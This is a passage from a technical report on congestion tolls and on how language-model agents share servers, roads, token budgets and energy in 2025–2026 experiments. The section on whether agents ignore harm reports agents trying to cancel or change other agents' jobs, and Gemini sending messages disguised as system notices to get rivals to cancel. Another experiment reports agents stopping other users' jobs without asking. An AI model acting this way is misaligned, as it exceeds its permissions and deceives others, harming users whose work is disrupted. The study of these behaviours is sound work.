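An operator that knows only the range of users' attitudes gains more from learning about the network than from learning the average attitude. But knowing only the network may not help at all, because the operator can't tell how users will respond to a toll.

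Very high tolls can make up for not knowing how much users mind paying. Brown and Marden, in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, propose charging κ · (c(x) + x · c′(x)) on every resource, where κ is a large number. When tolls are much larger than delays, everyone looks for the lowest toll, however much they mind paying. Each toll is proportional to the delay that one more user adds to the whole system, so users end up close to the optimum.

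In the example with endpoints A and B, if users count a unit of toll the same as a unit of delay, κ = 10 leaves about 5.2 units on B and gives a social cost of 75.06. But A's users pay a toll of 100 to use an endpoint with a delay of 10, and B's users pay slightly more. Nobody can leave in the model, but real customers surely would. These tolls still depend on each resource's delay function, so they don't replace finding tolls by trial.

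### Agents that never settle

A learning agent may keep changing its choice, so a guarantee about equilibria might not apply to it. Much of the guarantee still holds for an important class of learners, those with no regret. An agent has no regret if its average cost exceeds that of sticking to any single option by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over many rounds.

The earlier proof of the factor of 3 for marginal-cost tolls also applies to no-regret agents. It uses the equilibrium only to establish that no agent gains by switching alone to its choice in the optimum. In the long run, no-regret agents meet this condition on average, because an agent's choice in the optimum is one of the options it could have stuck to. The rest of the proof is algebra that holds in every round. The average social cost is therefore at most 3 times the optimum in the long run, even if agents never settle.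 The same reasoning applies to other price-of-anarchy bounds with proofs of this form.

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) point out in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that Q-learning, a common method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each option's value, isn't guaranteed to settle when many agents learn at once. They used this in Braess's network to steer Q-learners to the optimum without tolls, by choosing the signals the agents saw while learning. They expect that such signals wouldn't move no-regret learners, although rewards can.

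Other learners cycle or behave chaotically. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) cite such results in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* for multiplicative weights, a method in which agents choose each option with probability proportional to its weight and lower that weight more when the option's cost is higher. They propose measuring the price of learning, the expected social cost at a given moment divided by the optimal social cost. In their simulations, groups that learned faster gained more from new routes.

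Suppose 30 units of traffic choose between two identical endpoints whose delay equals their load. After each round, agents multiply each endpoint's weight by e^(−0.1 · cost), where cost is delay plus any toll. Without a toll, each round multiplies a small imbalance by about −0.5, and it soon disappears. With 60 units, the factor is −2, and the imbalance grows until about 93% of the traffic is on one endpoint in one round and on the other in the next. A toll equal to the delay causes the same cycling with only 30 units, because it doubles each endpoint's cost.

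Adding the marginal-cost toll to the 30-unit case doubles any difference in cost between the endpoints, because the toll equals the load. The agents then react as strongly as they did with 60 units and no toll, and 93% of them again move back and forth. Average delay is about 74% higher than with an even split. The toll therefore destabilizes a system that would otherwise have settled at its optimum. The guarantee for no-regret learners doesn't apply, because agents with such large swings have regret. A fixed toll doesn't amplify cost differences, and slower learning would also help.

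### Why tolls should change slowly

An operator that adjusts a toll by trial needs to know how agents responded to the last toll. The method for finding tolls without knowing the delays assumes that the operator observes the equilibrium in each trial. If the operator changes the toll before agents have finished responding, it mistakes a slow response for a weak one and raises the toll too far.

The rule that raises the toll on B by η times the load above 5 reached the right toll in a single round when η was 1 and agents responded in full. If agents instead close only a tenth of the gap to the new equilibrium each round, and B starts with ten units and no toll, the same η pushes the toll to almost 20, four times the right level, because B stays overloaded while agents are still learning to leave. By the time the toll has come back down, the load on B has fallen to about 2.3.

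With a step of 0.025, a quarter of the agents' learning speed, the load falls to 5 without overshooting, but it takes about 80 rounds to come within 0.5 of the target. That may be only minutes if agents choose an endpoint every few seconds. If their owners reconsider providers once a month, it is more than six years, and conditions will have changed long before then.

Smoothing can keep an operator from reacting to every fluctuation. Hankins, Certório and colleagues (2025) prove in *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* that large populations of learners can still reach an equilibrium when payoffs are averaged or delayed, if the system meets certain stability conditions. They don't calculate how slowly a toll should change.

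An operator using Sandholm's scheme doesn't need to wait for agents to settle, because the toll follows a fixed formula. The price changes with load, but the formula stays the same, so agents are always learning the same game. An operator that knows how steeply delay rises with load can therefore publish a formula and let the price move quickly. One that is still searching for the right toll has to change it slowly enough for agents to adapt.

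## How language-model agents behave on shared resources, 2025–2026

The theory of tolls assumes that agents respond to the costs they face and settle at an equilibrium. Language-model agents don't reliably do either. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, none of which used tolls, groups of agents did worse than they could have for three different reasons:

- Agents ignore harm to others. Each does what is best for itself, and the delay falls on the rest. This is the failure that Pigou described and that a toll is meant to correct.
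- Agents choose alike. They react to the same information in the same way and crowd onto one resource, although any of them would gain by leaving it.
- Agents don't act. They leave a bad situation as it is, although they have the means to improve it.

When a group of agents is worse off than it could be, checking whether any agent could do better by changing only its own choice helps identify the cause. If none could, the agents are ignoring the harm they do to others. If at least one could, the group isn't at an equilibrium, and the cause lies in how the agents decide.

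### Eighteen agents on Braess's network

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 agents choose routes for 40 rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the design came from a 2009 laboratory experiment with people. The first game has two equivalent routes, and an agent's cost is 210 plus 10 for every agent on its route. At an equilibrium, nine agents take each route and each agent's cost is 300. The second game adds a free link between the routes, as in Braess's network. Using the link then gives an agent the lowest cost whatever the others do, so at the only equilibrium all 18 agents use it and each agent's cost is 360.

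A language model remembers nothing between calls, so each prompt (the text sent to the model) has to describe the earlier rounds. Goodyear and colleagues tried eight descriptions, which combined three choices:

- the whole conversation so far, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a summary of past rounds;
- the agent's payoff in each round, or its regret, which is how much more it would have earned on the best route;
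- the routes everyone took, or only the agent's own.

The table shows how many of the 18 agents used the link, on average over all rounds. At the equilibrium all 18 would.

| Shown for each past round | Whole conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoff and own route | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own route | 17.5 | 17.7 |

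People averaged 14.8 in the same game, and two standard no-regret learning algorithms averaged about 13.8.

In the game without the link, each route averaged close to nine agents under most descriptions, but individual rounds were often very uneven. In a typical round, only about 15% of agents were on the less crowded route when they saw the whole conversation, compared with about 40% when they saw a summary. The average cost is 340 with a split of 15 to 3, compared with 300 with an even split.

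Goodyear and colleagues suspect, from reading the agents' explanations, that agents given the whole conversation reacted mainly to the latest round. Agents that saw everyone's routes tried to predict what the others would do next and often drew the wrong conclusion.

The same model facing the same costs can settle at the equilibrium or stay far from it, depending on how its prompt presents the past. Being close to the equilibrium isn't always good for the group. With the link, the equilibrium is worse for everyone than an even split, and the summaries generally lowered the agents' payoffs.

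### Agents that cooperate

Agents can also miss the equilibrium by cooperating. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games. One is a version of the Cournot game, an economic model in which each player chooses a quantity. It works much like sharing endpoint B from earlier in the report. For each unit an agent uses, its payoff is 15 minus the total number of units all agents use.

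With two agents, each uses 5 units at equilibrium and gains 25. If each used 3.75, the social optimum, each would gain about 28.1. The agents are like two fleet owners who each consider the delay they cause to their own traffic but not to the other's.

When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximize their gain in the current round only, repeated play led to the equilibrium. Agents maximizing their gain over several rounds could do better. In one run, both agents began with a use of 5. One cut its use to 4 in the second round and later to 3.75, the other followed, and both were at the social optimum by the fifth round.

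The researchers then made one agent raise its use to 5.625. The other raised its own to 5 in response, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut its use to 2.5. Cooperation also faded as the game neared its end. One agent raised its use to 4.5 in the ninth round and acted only in its own interest in the last round, when no future cooperation was left to protect.

In the other game, agents bid money for shares of a fixed capacity, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. The agents read in their prompt that if everyone cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. The prompt also included advice to signal with a low bid and punish anyone who took advantage. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 at equilibrium and gains 0.5, but each would gain 0.9 if both bid 0.1. Across three runs, the agents learned to keep their bids low.

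This second kind of cooperation does not reduce delay. The agents get the same service and pay its owner less, so it resembles collusion among customers more than the social optimum of a congestion game. An operator that sets prices by auction would have reason to worry about it.

Cooperation broke down when one agent valued the resource much more than the other. In larger groups that saw only the total of everyone's choices, agents behaved erratically and cooperation also failed. An agent can work out its own cost from the total alone, but not who is cooperating. Agents on a public API usually know even less. The evidence comes from only a few runs, and the prompt in the bidding game nearly stated the strategy, so the results show that such agents can cooperate but not how often they would.

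### A warning about the empty road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose each morning between two identical roads. A road used by n of the N agents takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so every trip takes 60 minutes when the agents split evenly. The agents did badly even though the even split is both the equilibrium and the social optimum, which means that self-interested agents that respond to travel times should need no toll.

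The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, without extended reasoning. Each agent saw the roads it had taken on the previous five days and its travel times, and was prompted to consider how other drivers might react. Ezaki and colleagues tested four versions of the daily report, running ten groups for 60 rounds with each.

| Daily report | Agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before | Mean travel time (minutes) |
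|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 4% | 95 |

Without a report, almost every agent changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth between roads. This does not happen in Rosenthal's proof that agents reach an equilibrium, because the agents in it move one at a time.

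With the warning, the crowd stayed on one road. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes but would take 26.4 if it alone switched. Few agents switched, and none of the ten groups had escaped the crowding when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds. In one run, 89% of the reasons agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Agents apparently avoided the emptier road because they expected everyone else to go there. These reasons may not reflect how the model decides, but they fit what the groups did.

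Direct evidence of the mistake helped only a little. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning lowered the mean from 95 to 86 minutes. Replacing the tip and warning at round 31 with travel times made agents switch roads, but at first almost all of them switched and blocked the other road instead. The mean fell to about 70 minutes over the following rounds.

Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the mean travel time was 71 minutes when every agent saw travel times, 65 when five received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of agents who see travel times choose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those who receive the warning, so the group splits roughly evenly between the two roads when 30% of its agents receive the warning.

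#### Other models and more reasoning

The mean travel time depends on two things, which the following formula separates:

mean time = 60 + 160 · [(f − ½)² + V].

Here f is the average share of agents choosing the road that was less crowded the day before, and V is the variance of that share across rounds. A group loses time if it consistently leans one way or if its choices vary a lot between rounds.

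The warning also made Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often. For Claude, f fell from 0.26 to 0.13, which alone would have added 12.5 minutes to the mean. But the group's choices also became steadier, which saved 9.8 minutes, so the mean rose by only about 3 minutes. Gemini's mean rose by about 5 minutes. Neither model became stuck on one road as GPT-5.4-mini did.

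Allowing GPT-5.4-mini to reason before answering reduced its mean time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. Newer models with more reasoning can still get stuck. GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, did so in all five runs with the tip alone, with a mean of 92 minutes.

#### People in the same game

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short travel times. The people averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip and warning, which is what they would average by flipping coins. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw travel times and 96 minutes when they saw the tip and warning.

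People differed from one another much more than the agents did. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time. Some people almost always followed it, while others almost always did the opposite, and they largely kept to these habits throughout the game. These differences may keep a human group balanced, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

Another 240 people played in mixed groups, all of which received the tip and warning.

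| Agents among the 20 players | Mean time for people | Mean time for agents | Mean time for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The more agents there were, the more often people took the road the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, people followed the tip 91% of the time. If all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, the trip takes the agents 80 minutes and the people 40. The actual averages were close to these times. The people didn't need to understand the agents to benefit. They guessed that about two thirds of the players were AI, whether the true share was 25% or 75%.

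A group of 15 agents and five people did better than a group of 20 agents, but most of the improvement went to the people. If this happened on real roads or servers, customers who delegated their choices to agents would wait longer than those who chose for themselves.

### Good news that leaves a server idle

One objection is that the warning was misleading, because it predicted a rush to the empty road that never came. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) therefore gave agents correct, useful news in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

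Sixteen agents each have one job to finish within four rounds, and each can send it to server A or server B. B can process two jobs a round. A is down for two rounds and then recovers with capacity for six, but the status report runs two rounds late, so it still lists A as unavailable. If a server receives too many jobs, it rejects some at random, and the agents that sent them have to try again.

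Agents first have to discover that A has recovered. Ezaki and colleagues tested agents when A had recovered but nobody had yet used it. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents with ordinary instructions made 1,152 decisions and never tried A. When the instructions included a 69-word explanation that A could recover, the result depended on the layout of the status report. With a compact report, about 1% of the agents tried A. With a longer report that gave the same capacities but added details such as a separate timestamp for each server, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents did. Like GPT-4o in the routing game, these much newer models were very sensitive to how information was presented.

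The researchers then let nine remaining agents see a record of one successful request to A. If m of them choose A and b choose B, the servers complete

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

jobs, which is at most 8. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to A and completed about 6 jobs, leaving B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.9.

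If the other eight agents all chose A, the ninth would do better to choose B. It would be certain to succeed at B, but would have only a 6/9 probability of success at A. Comparing four ways of choosing shows how much harm each problem does.

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed on average |
|---|---|
| A coordinator sends seven to A and two to B | 8 |
| Each picks A at random with the best probability, 74% | 7.40 |
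| Each picks A with the equilibrium probability, 81% | 7.29 |
| All pick A | 6 |

The group loses 0.6 jobs because nobody assigns the agents to servers, and only another 0.11 because the agents are self-interested. The largest loss, 1.29 jobs, comes from agents all making the same choice when even selfish agents would spread out. The agents hadn't learned how many others were competing, but telling them didn't solve the problem, and Haiku agents still all chose A.

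#### Giving agents different numbers

Agents with identical prompts have identical probabilities of choosing each server, so the researchers tried making the prompts differ. They added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group had the same number, and in another, each had its own. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

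| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini chose A about equally often with shared and different numbers, so the gain came from which agents chose A and when. Sol seemed to treat the number as a threshold. In a separate test, none of its agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while two thirds of those with a higher number did. When all the agents in a group had the same number, they moved together, sometimes to the wrong server.

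Claude Haiku ignored its random number unless told how to use it. When told to use B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, both Haiku and Sol agents complied exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of 8 because sometimes too many or too few agents drew a number below 0.22.

Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. Haiku and Luna lost nothing by sending everything to A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was one more round before the deadline. Agents that make the same choices may therefore seem harmless on a lightly used system and do damage only when it gets busy.

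### A shared budget that nobody manages

The agents on the two roads and the two servers made a choice in every round, but many agents on the overnight token budget described at the start of the report did nothing. Paliskara and colleagues gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent to manage a queue of jobs. The budget was too small for all the jobs, so somebody had to decide which to drop. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible, averaged over up to 25 scenarios.

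| Who manages the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serving every user | 64% | 32% |
| A separate agent for each user, able to send messages | 30% | 12% |
| A separate agent for each user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

In one scenario, four users share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their 92 jobs need 288 million. All the jobs start automatically and need about 15 hours to finish. If nobody intervenes, the jobs use 320,000 tokens a minute in total, and the budget runs out after a little over five hours, before any job has finished. Doing nothing is therefore not a selfish strategy, since an agent's own user gets nothing from it either.

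Agents were less likely to act in larger teams. The share that tried to change something at least once fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger teams also started later and used more tokens on jobs that never finished. Their lower scores were most strongly associated with these wasted tokens. In teams of sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, all activity had usually stopped by the final third of the night.

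The system let any agent stop any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled back other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times a night on average, and Opus 5 never did. Nights when this happened usually scored higher than other nights in the same scenario, presumably because it freed some of the budget, but they may have been worse for the users whose jobs were stopped.

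#### What a team lead changes

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own, to the Claude teams. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others the lead could only give advice. Teams with a lead did better at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent serving everyone, but teams of sixteen did not.

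Part of this gain may come from the instructions rather than from having a lead. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone."

In an experiment with shared test runners, four programmers each want a code change merged before a deadline. In the hardest version, one runner has 105 minutes for tests that need 130. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 65% of the best possible value and separate Sonnet 5 agents 55%, compared with 79% for one agent handling all four changes. Adding a lead without guidance lowered the teams' results to 38% and 44%. When the lead and the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead began by dropping the least important change, the teams achieved 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did just as well without a lead.

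Agents also failed to act on information they already had. In the researchers' simulated clinic, details about an urgent patient sometimes arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, so better communication alone wouldn't have been enough. A few firmer instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%.

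### Do agents ignore the harm they cause?

Language-model agents sometimes give weight to others' delay, unlike Pigou's drivers. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found this in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, where two agents shared a simulated test runner. One agent held 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its own six batches of tests. The other had no capacity and twelve much smaller batches, which needed 12,000 units in total, as much as one and a half of the first agent's batches.

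Cassel and colleagues ran 500 valid sessions across every pairing of five models. They also tested the same models on a real job queue, where one agent's six 18-minute jobs filled all the available time. A second agent had six 3-minute jobs and couldn't finish any unless the first gave up a place.

| Model holding the capacity | Sessions in which it gave some test-runner capacity away | Share of its own queued jobs it gave up |
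|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 16% |
| Grok 4.3 | 88% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 18% |

On the test runner, 325 of the 403 agents that gave anything gave exactly 12,000 units, the amount that would clear the other agent's backlog. On the queue, agents gave up an average of one or two of their six jobs, each of which takes as long as all six of the other agent's jobs. Most of these agents therefore gave up something without a toll when a small sacrifice could help another agent a great deal.

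The conditions were unusually favorable to sharing, though. There was only one other agent, it usually requested help, and nobody had told the first agent to put its own work first. Sharing also depended on the other agent's model. Opus 4.8 gave test-runner capacity to another Opus 4.8 in 75% of sessions but to other models in only 26%, although the need was the same.

On the queue, agents that needed capacity tried 153 times to cancel, delay or otherwise change the other agent's jobs, and only the system's permissions stopped them. Gemini also sent ten messages disguised as system notices to get the other agent to cancel its jobs.

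Restraint seems harder when harm is spread over several agents and many rounds. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), groups of four agents drew electricity from a shared reserve that refills over time. The reserve refills most at an intermediate level, so draining it too far reduces what everyone can draw later. The agents were told to maintain their own electricity supply. They couldn't communicate, but they could reduce their demand or contribute energy.

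Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 agents all preserved the reserve when their demand was no higher than the maximum refill, but overdrew it when demand exceeded the maximum refill by 10% or 20%. At 20%, the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds on average, and the agents then suffered shortages.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that an ideal planner acting for the whole group would have sustained the reserve. Four ideal, purely self-interested agents would have done so too, as long as each valued the next round's supply at 95% of the current round's. The actual groups behaved more like self-interested agents that care much less about the future. Ignoring harm to others therefore can't fully explain the depletion, because the agents also neglected their own later supply.

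## Tolls and their rivals for AI agents, 2025–2026

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put a price on the harm that simulated agents do to one another, but they rarely showed that price to the language models. They usually put it in a formula that other software solved, or in the payoffs of agents that followed fixed scripts. API providers charge for every call, but their listed prices don't change with load.

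### Charges in simulations

A tax made a large difference in a simulation of farming along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models nine households over 100 years. Each household decides every year how many fields to irrigate, and the water it takes is lost to households downstream and to a lake where they all fish.

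In one version, a language model drafts the game that neighboring households play, an expert corrects it, and a solver calculates the equilibrium for each pair. The tax on each field is τ times the total number of fields the two neighbors choose. It rises in proportion to total use, like the marginal-cost toll for a delay that grows linearly with use. But Shi and colleagues tried different values of τ rather than deriving it from the damage.

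| Tax rate τ | Poorest household's budget after 100 years | Richest household's budget | Households that both farmed and fished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −246 | 3,310 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 4,042 | 4,620 | 100% |
| 1 | 3,950 | 4,550 | 100% |

Without the tax, all but three upstream households were in debt within about ten years. With it, even the poorest household ended up with more than the richest had without it. A tax four times as high did almost as well.

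The language models never faced this tax. In other versions they made the irrigation decisions themselves, with prompts to be altruistic, balanced or self-interested, and the poorest household ended in debt every time. Part of the tax's large apparent advantage over an appeal to altruism comes from the solver, because even without the tax, the poorest household under the solver owed less than in any of the language models' runs.

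Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, showed a language model a toll. One agent represents a group of travelers. After each simulated day, it picks routes to use more, and a fixed rule moves more of the group onto them in steps that shrink over time. In one setting, about 69% of travelers paid 30 Hong Kong dollars to save 13 minutes, or about 138 dollars per hour saved.

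The response to the toll also changed when Sun and Li added another toll road that cost more and took about four minutes longer. Only 2% chose it, but the share on the original toll road rose from 69% to 74%. In another setting, adding an inferior toll road raised the original's share from 55% to 66%. A conventional equilibrium model predicts no change in either case.

The prompts encouraged human-like reasoning, so agents working for a company might respond differently. If they respond the same way, an API provider could move traffic to a paid tier just by listing a worse tier at a higher price. The toll alone didn't produce stable choices. The shares kept oscillating when the language model updated them itself.

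#### A charge that agents can't respond to

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, charged scripted agents for harm in general. The agents interacted in pairs, and each was charged a share ρ of the expected harm from their interaction. Raising ρ from 0 to 1 reduced the agents' total payoff from 262 to −67.5, but the average harmfulness of the interactions stayed at 0.315. The agents' scripts gave them no way to react to the charge.

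These figures exaggerate the cost of such a charge. The total payoff falls by about 33 for every 0.1 added to ρ, as it would if the agents paid more and nothing else changed. Nobody in the simulation receives the payments, whereas the revenue from a toll goes to someone. Both agents also bear the share ρ, so a pair pays for the harm twice when ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.5, when the pair pays once, the total payoff was still 97.

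In a companion simulation, letting agents adapt their standard for accepting an interaction reduced harmfulness by 34% and raised the total payoff by 137% at ρ = 1, compared with a fixed standard. The runs with language models tested other questions, such as whether hostile prompts made the agents behave worse.

#### A congestion price inside a router

*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) has the price closest to a marginal-cost toll. In the paper, an organization uses several models on its own servers to sort jobs into two classes, such as safe and unsafe prompts. A router can classify a job at once or first query one or more models. Each query has a fee and delays other jobs.

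Suppose a model can handle μ queries a second and receives Λ, and each second of delay costs h. The congestion price of one more query is then

h · μ/(μ − Λ)² = h/(μ − Λ) + h · Λ/(μ − Λ)².

The term h/(μ − Λ) is the cost of the query's own delay. The rest of the price is the cost of the delay it causes others, which is the toll derived earlier for a simple queue. With μ = 10, Λ = 8 and h = 1, the price is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. If a wrong answer costs 10 and the router is already 80% sure, the expected cost of an error is 2. Another query can save at most that much, which is less than its price, so the router should answer at once. At Λ = 5 the price is only 0.4, and another query may be worthwhile.

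In one set of numerical experiments, this router's total cost was 5.8% lower on average, and up to 24.4% lower, than that of a router that ignored waiting caused by load. The price is a number in the router's calculations. It isn't applied to the models the router queries, and no money changes hands. The prices are based on average loads, not on the queue at each moment. Guo and colleagues note that their framework doesn't directly cover external APIs that are also slowed by other customers' requests.

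### What API providers charge for

Providers sell faster and slower service at different prices. Mistral's *Priority Tier* costs 1.75 times the standard rate, and requests beyond the customer's agreed limits get standard service instead of failing. OpenAI renamed its priority service Fast mode in July 2026. Customers who use its *Flex processing* pay the lower batch rate and accept slower answers and occasional unavailability.

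Anthropic's *Service tiers* now labels the tiers as legacy and restricts priority to organizations that already have a capacity commitment. In an earlier version, Anthropic said that priority requests go ahead of all others, which makes overload errors less likely even at peak times. An older Anthropic price list gave a 50% discount for batch work.

These options encourage customers to say which work is urgent, and batch jobs can run when servers are less busy. But a standard request costs the same at the busiest moment of the day as at the quietest. A customer that buys priority pays a fixed premium, regardless of how many other requests its own overtake.

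In the queue described earlier, which can handle 10 requests a second, one more request delays others by a total of 0.2 seconds at a load of 5 requests a second and 990 seconds at a load of 9.9. A fixed surcharge worth 30 seconds of users' time would match that delay at a load of about 9.4, but it would be 150 times the delay at 5 and one thirty-third of it at 9.9. Such a surcharge can still help if the load usually stays near the level where the surcharge matches the delay.

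Website publishers have a different reason to charge agents and crawlers. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) models an advertisement as worth v if a person sees it and nothing if an agent does. Advertisers know what share of visitors are agents, a, but can't tell which ones, so they pay v · (1 − a). If agents make up 30% of traffic, an advertisement that would otherwise earn one cent earns 0.7 cents.

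People who send an agent to browse for them ignore the advertising revenue that publishers lose, and Hasan proposes a Pigouvian fee each time someone sends an agent. A toll based on delay would miss this loss. Hasan's model also implies that an individual publisher does better by charging agents for access than by blocking them or doing nothing. The work is theoretical and includes no data on charges in use.

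### Quotas

Rate limits already serve part of a toll's purpose, and they can work better than a fixed toll when delay rises steeply with load. In the earlier steep-curve example, where A's delay is 10 and B's is 10 · (x/10)¹⁰, an operator can reach the optimum by limiting B to 7.9 units or by charging a toll of 9.1. The table shows the social cost if A's delay then changes and the operator adjusts neither the limit nor the toll.

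| Delay on A | Optimum | Limit of 7.9 on B | Toll of 9.1 on B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 100.0 |
| 14 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 100.0 |

The limit stays close to the optimum because the best load on B varies only from 7.5 to 8.1, while the right toll varies from 5.5 to 12.7. When A's delay falls to 6, a toll of 9.1 drives everyone away from B, and the result is no better than if the operator had done nothing. A toll that followed the load along the whole curve would be right in all three cases, but the operator would have to know the curve to set it, whereas setting a limit only requires knowing roughly where the curve turns steep.

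But a limit doesn't determine who gets the 7.9 units. When the delay on A is 10, each place on B saves its user about 9.1, so agents have good reason to keep trying until they get one. Mumcu and Yilmaz warn that agents retrying failed requests on a shared API key can lock out the whole system. Dividing the limit among customers prevents this race but may give capacity to those that need it least. Anthropic, for example, raises an organization's limits partly based on its past use, which is a poor guide to how urgent its next request is.

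Shi and colleagues' simulation included something like a quota, in which a national authority predicted the river's flow from a 20-year average and allotted every household the same number of fields. Only the tax produced more overall wealth. But a quota can be as wrong as a toll if it comes from a bad forecast. The authority sometimes predicted more water than came, and farming eventually collapsed.

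### One coordinator

A coordinator that assigns every agent can prevent failures that quotas and tolls don't address. In the two-server experiment, it would have kept both servers busy. With the overnight token budget, one agent serving every user did much better than separate agents.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) simulated a central router that chooses which of eight agents should work on a task, adding an agent only if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of using it. The router achieved 99.5% of the best possible result with about two agents per task, while using all eight achieved only 38.8%. The simulation used made-up values for each agent's contribution and no language models.

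That is close to a coordinator's best case. The result fell to as little as 66% when the router had poor estimates of what agents would contribute, or when an extra agent could add more to a large team than to a small one. A real coordinator also has to estimate how urgent each job is, and owners who compete for its attention may exaggerate.

Ownership also limits what a coordinator can do. An API provider can send each request to whichever of its servers it likes, but it can't decide whether a customer's agent should send the request at all, wait an hour or use another provider. Different owners make those choices, and a price can influence them without anyone handing over control.

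### Agents that weigh the group's welfare

Instead of paying a toll, an agent could count the harm it does to others when it chooses. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's model from the start of the report, with five agents and a severity (damage per unit beyond capacity) of 1.6, an agent that takes one more unit from the overloaded resource gains 0.68, while the group loses 0.60.

Mumcu and Yilmaz give each agent a social weight, λ, between 0 and 1. The agent then maximizes

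(1 − λ) · its own payoff + λ · the group's average payoff.

The extra unit lowers the average payoff by 0.60/5 = 0.12. The agent therefore has no reason to take it if

(1 − λ) · 0.68 − λ · 0.12 ≤ 0,

which means that λ must be at least 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. For n agents and a severity of β, the threshold is (n − β)/(n − 1).

A weight of 0.85 on the average payoff is less selfless than it sounds, because the average includes the agent's own payoff. With five agents, its total weight on itself is 0.15 + 0.85/5 = 0.32, and its weight on each other agent is 0.85/5 = 0.17, so it has to count a loss to another agent only about 53% as much as a loss to itself. With 100 agents, λ would have to be 0.994, but the agent would still need to count others' losses only 62% as much as its own.

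A toll can remove the same incentive. The full external cost of the extra unit is 1.28, but a toll of 0.68, or 53% of that, is enough to cancel the agent's gain. With either a social weight or a toll, the agent needs to take into account just over half of the harm it does to others.

| Toll per unit | Gain from one more unit below capacity | Gain from one more unit above capacity |
|---|---|---|
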